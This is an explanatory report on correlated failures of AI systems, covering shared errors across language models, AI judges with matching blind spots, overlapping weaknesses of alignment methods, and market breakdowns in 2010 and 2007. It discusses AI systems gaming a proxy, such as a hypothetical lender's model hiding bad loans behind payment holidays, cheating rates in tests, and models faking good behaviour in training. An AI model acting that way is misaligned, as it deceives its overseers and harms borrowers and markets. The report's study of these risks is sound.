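None of the usual checks measured the true goal independently, and none exposed the failure. ChatGPT's problem came out quickly because ChatGPT had millions of users, and any of them could recognize the problem from one conversation and compare the model with the previous week's. Adding patients to the health-care algorithm did not make its failure easier for any one patient to see, and hospitals had no obvious alternative to compare it with because cost was the standard measure across the industry.

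Outcome delay therefore explains less than it appears to in the worked model. In that model, the collapse lag is *θ*/*r* + *τ*, where *θ* is the amount of visible trouble that makes the lender take notice. The health-care algorithm had a short *τ*, because the evidence was in the records within a year. But nobody was comparing the scores with illness, so no amount of trouble would have been noticed, and *θ* was in effect infinite. A higher speed *r* can't shorten the lag when *θ* is infinite. The invented lender's payment holidays are closer to this case than to the GPT-4o update, although the lender does eventually run out of cash.

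A sharp change also makes gaming easier to detect, if someone is measuring the true outcome. A hospital that tracked patients' health every month would probably notice an abrupt fall like those in Pan and colleagues' simulations, but one that tracked only costs could miss it, however fast it happened.

These cases may also make it look as if proxy failures are found sooner than they usually are, because any failures that nobody has found yet are missing from the comparison.

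## Evidence on whether AI systems fail together

In the worked model, correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, but it affects whether they happen one at a time or all in the same year. AI systems can err together because many of them run on the same underlying model, or because separately trained models have learned the same mistakes.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, say that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at a model supplier, because one fault could produce claims from many customers at once. Market share shows how far a fault could spread, but not whether a customer would be safer with a rival's model, which depends on how similar the models' mistakes are.

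### The same mistakes in different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60 percent of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

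Some of this agreement may arise only because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, but the shared errors would still be just as risky for people who rely on several models.

The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. The researchers compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Goel and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

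### Language models as traders

Exam questions may be a poor guide to how AI systems behave when they act. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

Any sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so agreement about that doesn't indicate a shared fault. To remove it, Ross and colleagues split each trade into two parts:

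trade = *λ* × (true value − price) + remainder

Here *λ* (lambda) is how strongly a model trades on mispricing, estimated separately for each model. The remainder is everything else, such as following a trend or trusting an analyst, and isn't necessarily a mistake. Across many traders, independent remainders largely cancel out, while correlated ones push the price in one direction.

The remainders were more correlated between more capable models. Capability and shared provider together accounted for 48 percent of the variation in correlation across pairs of models when Ross and colleagues measured capability by users' ratings of chatbots, and 58 percent when they used an exam. With correlation this high, about half of a single model's variance would remain no matter how many such models traded.

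Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but the panel was too small to show much about providers. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies. Only seven took part, so only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. The capability result is also less certain than it looks, because each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model could affect all six.

Kim and colleagues compared 2,485 pairs of models on their smaller leaderboard and over 60,000 on the larger. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. Ross and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size. A lender that switches suppliers therefore probably gains some independence, but not much if both suppliers' models are among the best.

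Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for a single asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Each run mixed copies of one language model with traders who bought and sold at random, and the researchers repeated each condition with five random seeds. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. When all the traders were language models, the remaining error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the highest general capability scores of the three but did worst because it traded the most cautiously when the price differed from the true value.

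The result reversed when the traders all received the same false commentary. In every round they read eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. If the price is 100 and the true value has just risen to 120, a trader who trusts the estimate buys, but one who believes the commentary values the asset at 92 to 96 and sells. In markets made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54 percent of Haiku's and 68 percent of Gemini's. With neutral commentary, the figure was 100 percent for all three.

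This is good evidence that a shared false input can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, although Ross and colleagues ran each condition with only three seeds. It is weaker evidence that capable models are dangerous because they think alike. All the language-model traders in a run used the same model and read the same text, so they would have erred together even if the leading models differ greatly from one another. The random traders also had an advantage, because they read nothing and so the false claim could not mislead them. People who heard the same false claim from eight sources might have sold too, but the experiment had no human traders.

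### Automatic rules that sell at the same time

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Saurabh Kohli, 2026; not the Kohli who studied panels of AI judges) reaches a different conclusion about what makes markets fall. It simulates AI advisers that manage clients' holdings of 20 stocks. Each adviser gets its opinions about the stocks from one of a few model providers. Many also follow automatic risk rules. One common rule sells stocks when volatility rises, and another halves a client's holdings after a 15 percent loss.

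Kohli first works out how many independent decision-makers the advisers amount to when there are very many clients:

effective number = 1/[(1 − *h*) × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *H*)]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in opinions that is specific to each client. The rest of the variation comes from the models, and *c* is the share of that part that is common to all providers. Kohli sets *h* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.48. *H* is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. It was 0.66 for consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent of use. These values give an effective number of 2.0. If the market were instead split among a very large number of tiny providers, *H* would be close to zero and the effective number would rise only to 3.5.

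This doesn't independently confirm the findings of Ross and colleagues, because Kohli took the value of *c* from their paper.

In Kohli's simulation, concentration among providers does not make market-wide selling worse, even though it leaves so few independent opinions. Kohli measures tail liquidation, which is how far the advisers' own trading pushes the market down over five days in the worst 1 percent of cases. When advisers manage 5 percent of the market, tail liquidation is about 1.4 percent, and it is no higher with a single provider than with fully independent opinions.

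The reason is that opinions mostly move money from one stock to another. If every adviser likes the same company, its shares become crowded, but the advisers pay for them by selling other shares. The whole market falls when advisers reduce their total holdings together, and the risk rules make them do this because they all respond to the same volatility. Kohli tested several remedies:

| Change to the simulated advisers | Change in tail liquidation |
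|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | +0.2% |
| Strong random noise added to each adviser's opinions | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A participation breaker, which caps advisers' trading when their combined flow gets too large | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different advisers | −52% |
| Spread trades, breaker and different settings together | −63% |

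The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients. Of the single remedies, varying the settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, and spreading out trades worked best for rules that respond to losses.

Kohli also compared these advisers with a slower kind that had the same opinions but reviewed each client about once a month, on staggered dates. The fast advisers caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail liquidation, though this estimate is rough and combines the effect of speed with that of staggering. It suggests that the same advice can become more dangerous when everyone acts on it immediately. When Kohli replayed real share prices with advisers managing 10 percent of the market, the advisers deepened the fast crash of 2020 by about 8.6 percentage points. They didn't deepen the slower fall of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

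According to both papers, adding providers cannot remove the behavior that all providers' models share, and shared misinformation is dangerous. In Kohli's simulation, a false signal that reached every provider pushed the market down by about 1.2 percent, whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares. Concentration mattered when the signal reached only one provider. The market then fell by about 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of advisers and by 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent.

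Ross and colleagues call the correlation between models' actions a central determinant of market-wide danger, but in Kohli's simulations the similarity of advisers' opinions is a poor predictor of how severe a sell-off will be. Much of this disagreement comes from how they designed their simulated markets. Ross and colleagues simulated a single asset, so traders who shared a low opinion of it had nothing else to buy, and selling it meant selling the whole market. Their traders also had no automatic risk rules. They also disagree about remedies. Ross and colleagues suggest that perturbing models' inputs might make them behave less alike. Kohli tried something similar by adding noise to the advisers' opinions, which greatly increased trading and made the worst falls larger.

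Kohli's market is more realistic because it has many stocks and risk rules, but it models advisers with equations rather than language models. It also leaves out investors who might anticipate the selling and buy, or sell before others do. Neither simulation can show how large the effect would be in a real market.

Both mechanisms could matter for the invented lenders. If one supplier's model has learned the payment-holiday trick, the situation is like a false signal reaching a single provider, and spreading the lenders across ten suppliers would limit the damage. Diversification will help much less if every supplier rewards its model for the same 90-day figure, because the same reward would encourage the trick in all the models. Once defaults begin, lenders whose systems all stop lending when defaults pass 5 percent will stop at about the same time. Varying that threshold could help even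 if the models are identical.

### Judges that miss the same errors

Shared errors can do harm long before a collapse, because developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same test, with 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41.

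Kim and colleagues describe how a judge model can give higher marks to models similar to itself. It marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. It also underrates better models, because it can't recognize a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Goel and colleagues found that similarity correlates with higher marks, but say they haven't shown that it causes them. To show that, they would need a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

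In the worked model, a judge with the same blind spots raises *θ*, the amount of divergence needed before anyone notices. Suppose the lender uses an AI auditor that recognizes only half of the bad loans, even after borrowers have defaulted. Divergence must then reach 20 percent before 10 percent is visible. At the original speed, the lender finds out after 26 months instead of 16, when 26 percent of its loans are bad, and accumulated damage rises from 128 to 338. If many lenders rely on the same auditor, they all find out late, which makes the failure more widespread.

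Adding auditors helps only if they miss different bad loans. Three auditors that each miss half the bad loans would together miss one in eight if their errors were independent, but still half if they all missed the same ones.

Experiments suggest that the leading models are often closer to the second case. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their effective number of independent judges was 1.4. Guneet Kohli tested nine judges and found that all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, far less often than nine independent judges would be when they agreed.

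Human judges also share errors, but apparently fewer than models do. Across three sets of items, Guneet Kohli reports an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison may understate how often people share errors, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

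Using a different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models built for grading. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper mentions several possible causes, including overly literal reading of the grading criteria and disagreement among the human graders.

Adding weaker judges can improve a panel. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On a set of questions about safe responses, the mixed panel's majority was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On the general test, the three-model panel did better, at 93 percent compared with 92. A developer therefore can't assume that either accuracy or variety always matters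 more, and has to check both panels against answers that people trust.

### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

Developers also combine several safety methods to protect against failure. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether those methods would fail under the same conditions. Suppose a developer has ten safeguards, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they always coincide.

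Even a little correlation between safeguards removes most of the benefit of having several. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the ten safeguards all work or all fail together, and a 99 percent chance that they are independent. The chance of total failure is then about one in a thousand, ten million times higher than with full independence.

Dung and Mai examined seven safety methods and seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods are relatively cheap: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. These three share five of the seven conditions. As AI becomes more capable, training on human ratings might fail because people can't accurately rate work far beyond their own abilities, and the other two might fail if one generation of models is suddenly much more capable than the last. All three might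 also fail if a model learns early to fake good behavior, or if judging a task is about as hard as doing it.

The last of these weaknesses matters most for proxy gaming, because a reward based on human judgments becomes a poor proxy when people can't tell good work from bad. Dung and Mai think it also affects debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Adding debate to the three cheaper methods would therefore protect less against gaming than the number of methods suggests.

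Some combinations look more promising, such as debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a model that is faking good behavior, while representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly and so doesn't depend on people judging the model's work. Both would still fail if good behavior in training didn't carry over to new situations. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act, is the only method that avoids that weakness. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it.

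Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Their table lists one method as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Methods that share a weakness may also fail at different times. For example, human ratings might become unreliable years before human judges can no longer follow a debate, and the first failure could then serve as a warning about the second.

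### When agreement does no harm

AI systems can agree because they are all correct. In the market with sound information, adding language models improved prices because they all traded toward the true value. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning a shared algorithm merely by analogy with farming, where planting one crop raises the risk that the whole harvest fails. They doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people will be rejected everywhere.

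Kim and colleagues' simulated job market partly supports both sides. Each of twenty firms ranks applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviews its top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants get no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms' rankings were independent and random. Some of those applicants may be unsuitable. When the firms fill a limited number of jobs, they hire the best applicants if they use the newest models. Those models' errors are more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighs the loss of variety. Among the markets that use language models, however, firms do worst when they all use the same randomly chosen one.

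If every firm overlooks the same good applicant, someone else still gets the job, so the number of people hired hardly changes. Lending has no such safeguard, so the losses add up when every lender makes the same kind of bad loan.

Shared errors aren't inevitable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same person. The paper's goal is to train models that are individually accurate but less likely to be wrong together, which would avoid a choice between accuracy and variety.

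Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. In tests by the security company Gray Swan (2026), the rate ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for an OpenAI model to 62.8 percent for a Google model. Such a large difference limits how closely two models' failures can match. Even if the OpenAI model cheated only when the Google model did, the correlation between their cheating could not exceed about 0.07. Customers who switched from the Google model to the OpenAI model would avoid most of the cheating, however similar the two models are in other ways.

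The maximum possible correlation is much higher for models that cheat at similar rates. It is about 0.7 for two models that cheat in 4 and 8 percent of runs, but the rates alone aren't enough to tell how close the true correlation is to that limit. Testers would also have to record which tasks each model cheats on and count the overlap. Studies of wrong answers routinely do this, but a model's wrong answers on an exam don't show which proxies it will learn to game.

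Measurements on ordinary tasks could also miss correlation that appears only in a crisis. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a model by Qiu and Han in which AI traders interpret the state of the market in similar ways. The traders' forecasts look varied in calm times but become more alike under stress. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason for regulators to test AI systems in simulated crises as well as in normal conditions.

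## What two market breakdowns show about tight coupling

AI systems that make the same mistakes are more dangerous when their failures spread faster than anyone can respond. Financial markets are a good place to study this because computers have traded in them for decades and exchanges record every trade. In May 2010, US share prices crashed and largely recovered in just over half an hour. In August 2007, hedge funds with similar holdings suffered four days of record losses, after weeks of selling that few of them seem to have understood.

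### Perrow's two conditions

Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators relied on two instruments that measured stand-ins for what they needed to know. A light in the control room went off when the controls signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve moved, so the operators thought it was shut. A gauge seemed to show that the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

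Perrow argued that two features of a system make such accidents hard to avoid. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see or understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that processes can't wait, steps have to happen in a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. People can rely only on the buffers and substitutes that the designers planned. Perrow called accidents in systems with both features "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they happen often.

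A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways, so engineers can foresee most failures. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a department makes a bad appointment or loses its records, people can postpone decisions and work around the problem. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought this creates a dilemma for whoever runs it. Tight coupling requires fast responses planned in advance, while complexity requires people on the spot who can work out what is happening. Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

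Perrow placed industries on these two scales by judgment and had no way to measure their positions. That makes it easy to call a system tightly coupled after it has failed. Market records are useful partly because they show, to the second, how much time people had to intervene.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and which were worth about $50,000 each. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report later that year. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

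At 2:32 p.m., on a day that was already volatile, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program's target was to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to the regulators, the company had made an earlier sale of this kind using both manual trading and programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole sale this time.

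At first there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets. They bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that follows the same index. This passed the selling on to the stock market. Then the high-frequency traders began to sell as well. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the combined selling pushed the futures down about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44, and SPY fell by the same amount.

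The worst came a minute later. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts because they were mostly reselling to one another. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. By 2:45:28, offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

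At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had built this safeguard for stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. In a thin market, one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The pause begins if these orders would push the E-mini outside a range of 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders can add, change or cancel orders, but nobody can buy or sell. The exchange then finds a new price by auction, as it does every morning. IFM (2011) notes that the pause came just as the E-mini reached its low for the day.

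When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price of the E-mini steadied and soon began to rise, but many individual shares and funds kept falling. Stop-loss orders reached the market when few people were offering to buy. Some were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that nobody expects to use, so a few shares sold for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

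By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its level before the drop, and most shares were back at ordinary prices. The exchanges cancelled trades that were 60 percent or more off the earlier price, but sales at half that price stood. The Dow Jones index, which had dropped by nearly 1,000 points, closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

### Trading volume as a failed proxy

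The selling program used volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb. This is sensible on an ordinary day, because heavy trading usually means many people want to buy. But volume counts every trade. If the same contract passes through ten traders in a few seconds, volume rises by ten, even though nobody may want to keep it.

During those 15 seconds of hot-potato trading, high-frequency traders added more than 27,000 contracts to the volume but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume, so this trading raised its selling target by about 2,400 contracts, about twelve times as many as the firms had absorbed.

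The program's own sales also added to the volume. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells *s* contracts a minute, its steady rate is:

*s* = 0.09 × (10,000 + *ks*), so *s* = 900/(1 − 0.09*k*)

With *k* = 1, the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute. With *k* = 5 it settles at about 1,640, and with *k* = 10 at 9,000. With *k* above about 11, it sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts. These figures are invented, but they show how a rule that is harmless in a calm market can cause accelerating sales in a nervous one, without any change to the program. The correlated automation failure that Christiano describes has the same kind of threshold.

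The program's fixed rule relied on a link between volume and demand, which its own selling helped to break. Nobody was gaming the proxy, since the program neither learned nor gained anything from a high volume figure. This is close to Goodhart's original point about monetary policy, and it means that a proxy can fail at machine speed even if no system has found a way to game it.

It is less clear how much of the crash the program caused. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that some 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., and that the regulators' early findings highlighted one firm that sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the data company Nanex, which argued that the seller never used orders that would execute at once. They also cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the seller's orders were of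 this kind and half were limit orders, which set a minimum price and may have to wait for a buyer. In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that these orders had contributed to the imbalance.

The timing of the sale also suggests that the program alone didn't cause the collapse. The price collapsed as the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or some 2,700 a minute, but rose as it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, more than twice as fast. By then real buyers had returned to the market, so high volume again reflected real buying, as the program's designers had assumed it would.

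### Fast traders that behaved as usual

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the high-frequency traders' computers malfunctioned or abruptly changed how they traded during the crash. They had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including which account was on each side. They used the first three days to pick out accounts that traded a lot without building up large positions. They called the most active of these High Frequency Traders and the others Market Makers. Then they compared how each group's holdings and the price changed second by second before and during the crash.

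The High Frequency Traders kept the same pattern when prices fell. On all four days, they tended to buy during seconds when the price was rising and sell during seconds when it was falling. The slower Market Makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

Neither group had ever been willing to hold many contracts. Over the four days, their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000, while the fund company wanted to sell 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that this fits theories in which intermediaries can carry limited risk and take on more only after a large drop in price. On May 5 this limit did no visible harm, because no seller needed the two groups to hold more.

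An inspector who examined any one of the fast traders on May 5 would have seen the same behavior as on May 6 and probably approved it. In Perrow's terms, the components worked and the danger came from how they interacted. AI systems that pass every test individually could be dangerous together in the same way. Monitoring them for unusual behavior might not help either, because in 2010 it was the slower traders whose behavior changed.

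The High Frequency Traders' behavior could still do harm even if it didn't change. On the three days before the crash, when they bought in a given second, the price rose in the next one and stayed higher for 20 seconds. They also bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at the old price. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this with theories in which slightly faster traders profit from the outdated offers of slower ones. This costs a market maker a little money on a normal day and might be a good reason to leave the market during a crash, although the study doesn't show that this is why the Market Makers changed their behavior.

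The finding covers only the E-mini, while the most extreme prices were in individual shares. The High Frequency Trader group may represent only some kinds of fast trading. The CFTC and SEC drew on an early version of this study, so their report is not entirely independent confirmation.

Even this very fast failure may have built up more slowly. The regulators described liquidity as thinning before the big sale started. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a study by Easley and colleagues that found abnormal levels of "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the crash. This measures how likely intermediaries are to be trading with people who know more than they do. Prices were public every second, but it was much harder to see how much selling the market could absorb.

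### The hedge fund losses of August 2007

The hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 had built up their common weakness over a much longer time. Most were "market neutral" funds run by statistical models. They bought shares that looked cheap and sold short, or bet against, shares that looked expensive, so that market-wide rises and falls would roughly cancel out. Many of them judged which shares were cheap in similar ways, for example by comparing a company's share price with its earnings or book value, so they ended up with similar portfolios even if their managers never spoke to one another.

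From August 6 to August 9, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) cites figures from the *Wall Street Journal*. A key fund at Renaissance Technologies, which had one of the best records in the industry, had lost 8.7 percent since the start of the month. One of Highbridge's funds was down 18 percent, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week.

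Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when someone had to close out one or more large portfolios quickly, probably to raise cash or reduce borrowing after losses in an unrelated market. Closing them out lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money and had to reduce their own positions, which moved prices further.

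Borrowing makes this loop powerful. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its investors' money and $8 billion of positions, and the positions lose 2 percent. The $160 million loss leaves $840 million of investors' money. To return to its original 8-to-1 ratio of positions to investors' money, the fund has to close more than $1 billion of positions, leaving about $6.7 billion, while funds with similar portfolios are doing the same.

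Hedge funds don't publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo looked for traces of the selling in share prices. They simulated five portfolios that picked shares using well-known measures. During July, the three that bought cheap shares declined steadily, while the two that followed recent trends in prices or earnings gained. They inferred that someone was already closing a large portfolio of cheap shares. They also found a 45-minute burst of selling on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6, from the opening of trading until 1 p.m.

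Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which buys shares that have just fallen and sells shares that have just risen. It made money before and after the week of August 6 but lost money during it. Traders who could hold their positions for longer did better. They conclude that firms which normally buy when others sell had started to withdraw their money on August 8, and that this made the losses worse.

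The funds could see prices, but none of them could see how many others held the same portfolio. Khandani and Lo had written in an earlier paper that people in the industry knew what had happened, but they later thought that those involved "may not have been fully aware of the broader milieu". Goldman Sachs Asset Management, whose own fund lost money, wrote afterwards that it wasn't clear there had been any obvious warning signs. The analyst Rothman found that the funds' risk models had mostly understated the danger, because nobody had calibrated them for a market in which these funds had become their own asset class.

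Such a risk model is also a proxy. It uses past price movements to estimate how much a fund could lose, but those prices come from a time when fewer funds followed the same strategy. Each new fund that adopts the strategy makes the estimate less reliable for all the others, and past returns may not show this. The outcome somewhat resembles a thousand lenders licensing the same model, except that these managers built their own models and arrived at much the same portfolios.

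On Friday, August 10, the strategies rebounded strongly, as one would expect if forced selling had moved the prices and the companies themselves were no worse than before. But not every fund recovered its losses, and several managers collapsed. Suppose a fund had lost $200 million by Thursday and closed half its positions to satisfy its lenders. If prices then returned to where they started, it would recover only $100 million.

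Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses speculative and tentative, and tell readers to be as skeptical as they are. The July date is probably the least secure part. They describe July's decline in the cheap-share portfolios as unremarkable in itself. It became meaningful only because of what happened in August, so a fund manager who noticed it at the time would have had little reason to sell.

### What a pause can and cannot restore

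Both markets recovered quickly because the fall in prices had little to do with the value of the companies. A firm whose shares sold for a penny at 2:47 had the same factories and customers as at 2:30. Buyers could see the low price, compare it with what they already knew about the firm, and profit by correcting it. The true outcome had hardly begun to fall, whereas a hidden proxy failure has usually done its damage before anyone discovers it.

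| | Flash crash, 2010 | Hedge fund losses, 2007 | Lenders with a gamed proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | Minutes, perhaps hours | Weeks of selling, after a longer period of crowding | Months of payment holidays |
| What people could see | Prices, every second | Prices, but not other funds' positions | A 90-day record that looked good |
| Underlying value | Largely intact | Largely intact | Bad loans |
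| Effect of a pause | Lets buyers return | Might spare funds some forced sales | Stops new payment holidays |

The invented lenders could suffer either kind of damage. When a common funder became alarmed about one bad lender and refused to renew credit to the 999 sound ones, the sound lenders' loans were still good. A pause of a few weeks would have let them prove it, much as the five-second pause gave buyers a chance to return to the E-mini. If all the lenders' AI systems have been hiding bad loans, a regulator can switch the systems off in an afternoon, but the borrowers still won't be able to repay their loans.

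We can put rough numbers on this for a single lender with $200 million of loans. In the worked model, the slower system leaves 16 percent of the loans bad at exposure. If half the money in those loans is never repaid, the lender loses $16 million. If frightened creditors then demand repayment at once, and the lender has to sell its sound loans at a 20 percent discount, it loses another $33.6 million. A pause on the creditors' demands could prevent the second loss, which is about two thirds of the total, but not the first.

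With the system that is ten times as fast, 70 percent of the loans are bad by the time the gaming is exposed. The lender loses $70 million on them and only $12 million from selling the sound loans in a hurry. A pause would save only that $12 million, about 15 percent of a total loss that is larger than with the slower system. In this example, faster gaming increases the share of the damage that a circuit breaker can't prevent.

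A pause also has to last long enough for someone to learn the truth. Five seconds was long enough because trading computers act quickly and the information buyers needed was already public. Payment holidays hide bad loans for six months, so if a regulator froze the lenders for a week, people would learn little unless auditors spent that week reading loan files.

The E-mini breaker had a reliable trigger because it responded to the price, which was what had gone wrong. If a regulator set a breaker for the lenders to act when the 90-day figure got worse, it would never act, because the system is keeping that figure high. A trigger based on cash received would work better.

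For some systems, stopping is itself harmful. Nobody is much worse off if they can't trade futures for five seconds, but a town whose lenders all stop lending may lose shops and jobs. In the flood example, halted lending is how the failure spreads from one region to the next. Breakers can also change behavior before they act, so Perrow's warning about safety devices applies to them. In January 2016 China introduced rules that ended stock trading for the day if the market fell 7 percent. The market closed early twice in the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rules. Many people blamed the rules for encouraging investors to sell before trading stopped.

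Real losses and tight coupling can occur together. Khandani and Lo cite an estimate by the economist Markus Brunnermeier that the expected losses on US mortgages in the 2007–2008 crisis were about as large as those from a 2 to 3 percent drop in the US stock market, which isn't very unusual. Brunnermeier mainly emphasized how falling prices and forced sales amplified those losses. Rescues and pauses can limit that amplification, but they don't fix the bad mortgages. Perrow argued in 2010 that the wider crisis wasn't a normal accident, because key people in finance had known about the risks they were creating. On that view, coupling explains why the damage spread so far, but not why the loans were bad.

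So the two cases are good evidence about how failures spread, but they tell us less about how people recover from a decayed outcome and probably make recovery look too easy. They also lend some support to each of the main views of faster AI. The flash crash began and ended quickly and left detailed records, while the 2007 losses came from a weakness that had grown while the funds' results looked excellent.

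### The Bank of England on AI trading agents

In 2026 the Bank of England considered several times how AI agents might affect markets like these. In an April letter, it said the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms made more use of advanced AI. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

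In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went furthest on circuit breakers. She said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in similar ways to the same triggers could make prices more volatile when markets are under stress, especially if their objectives have drifted from what their owners intended. Breeden said the Bank could explore guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

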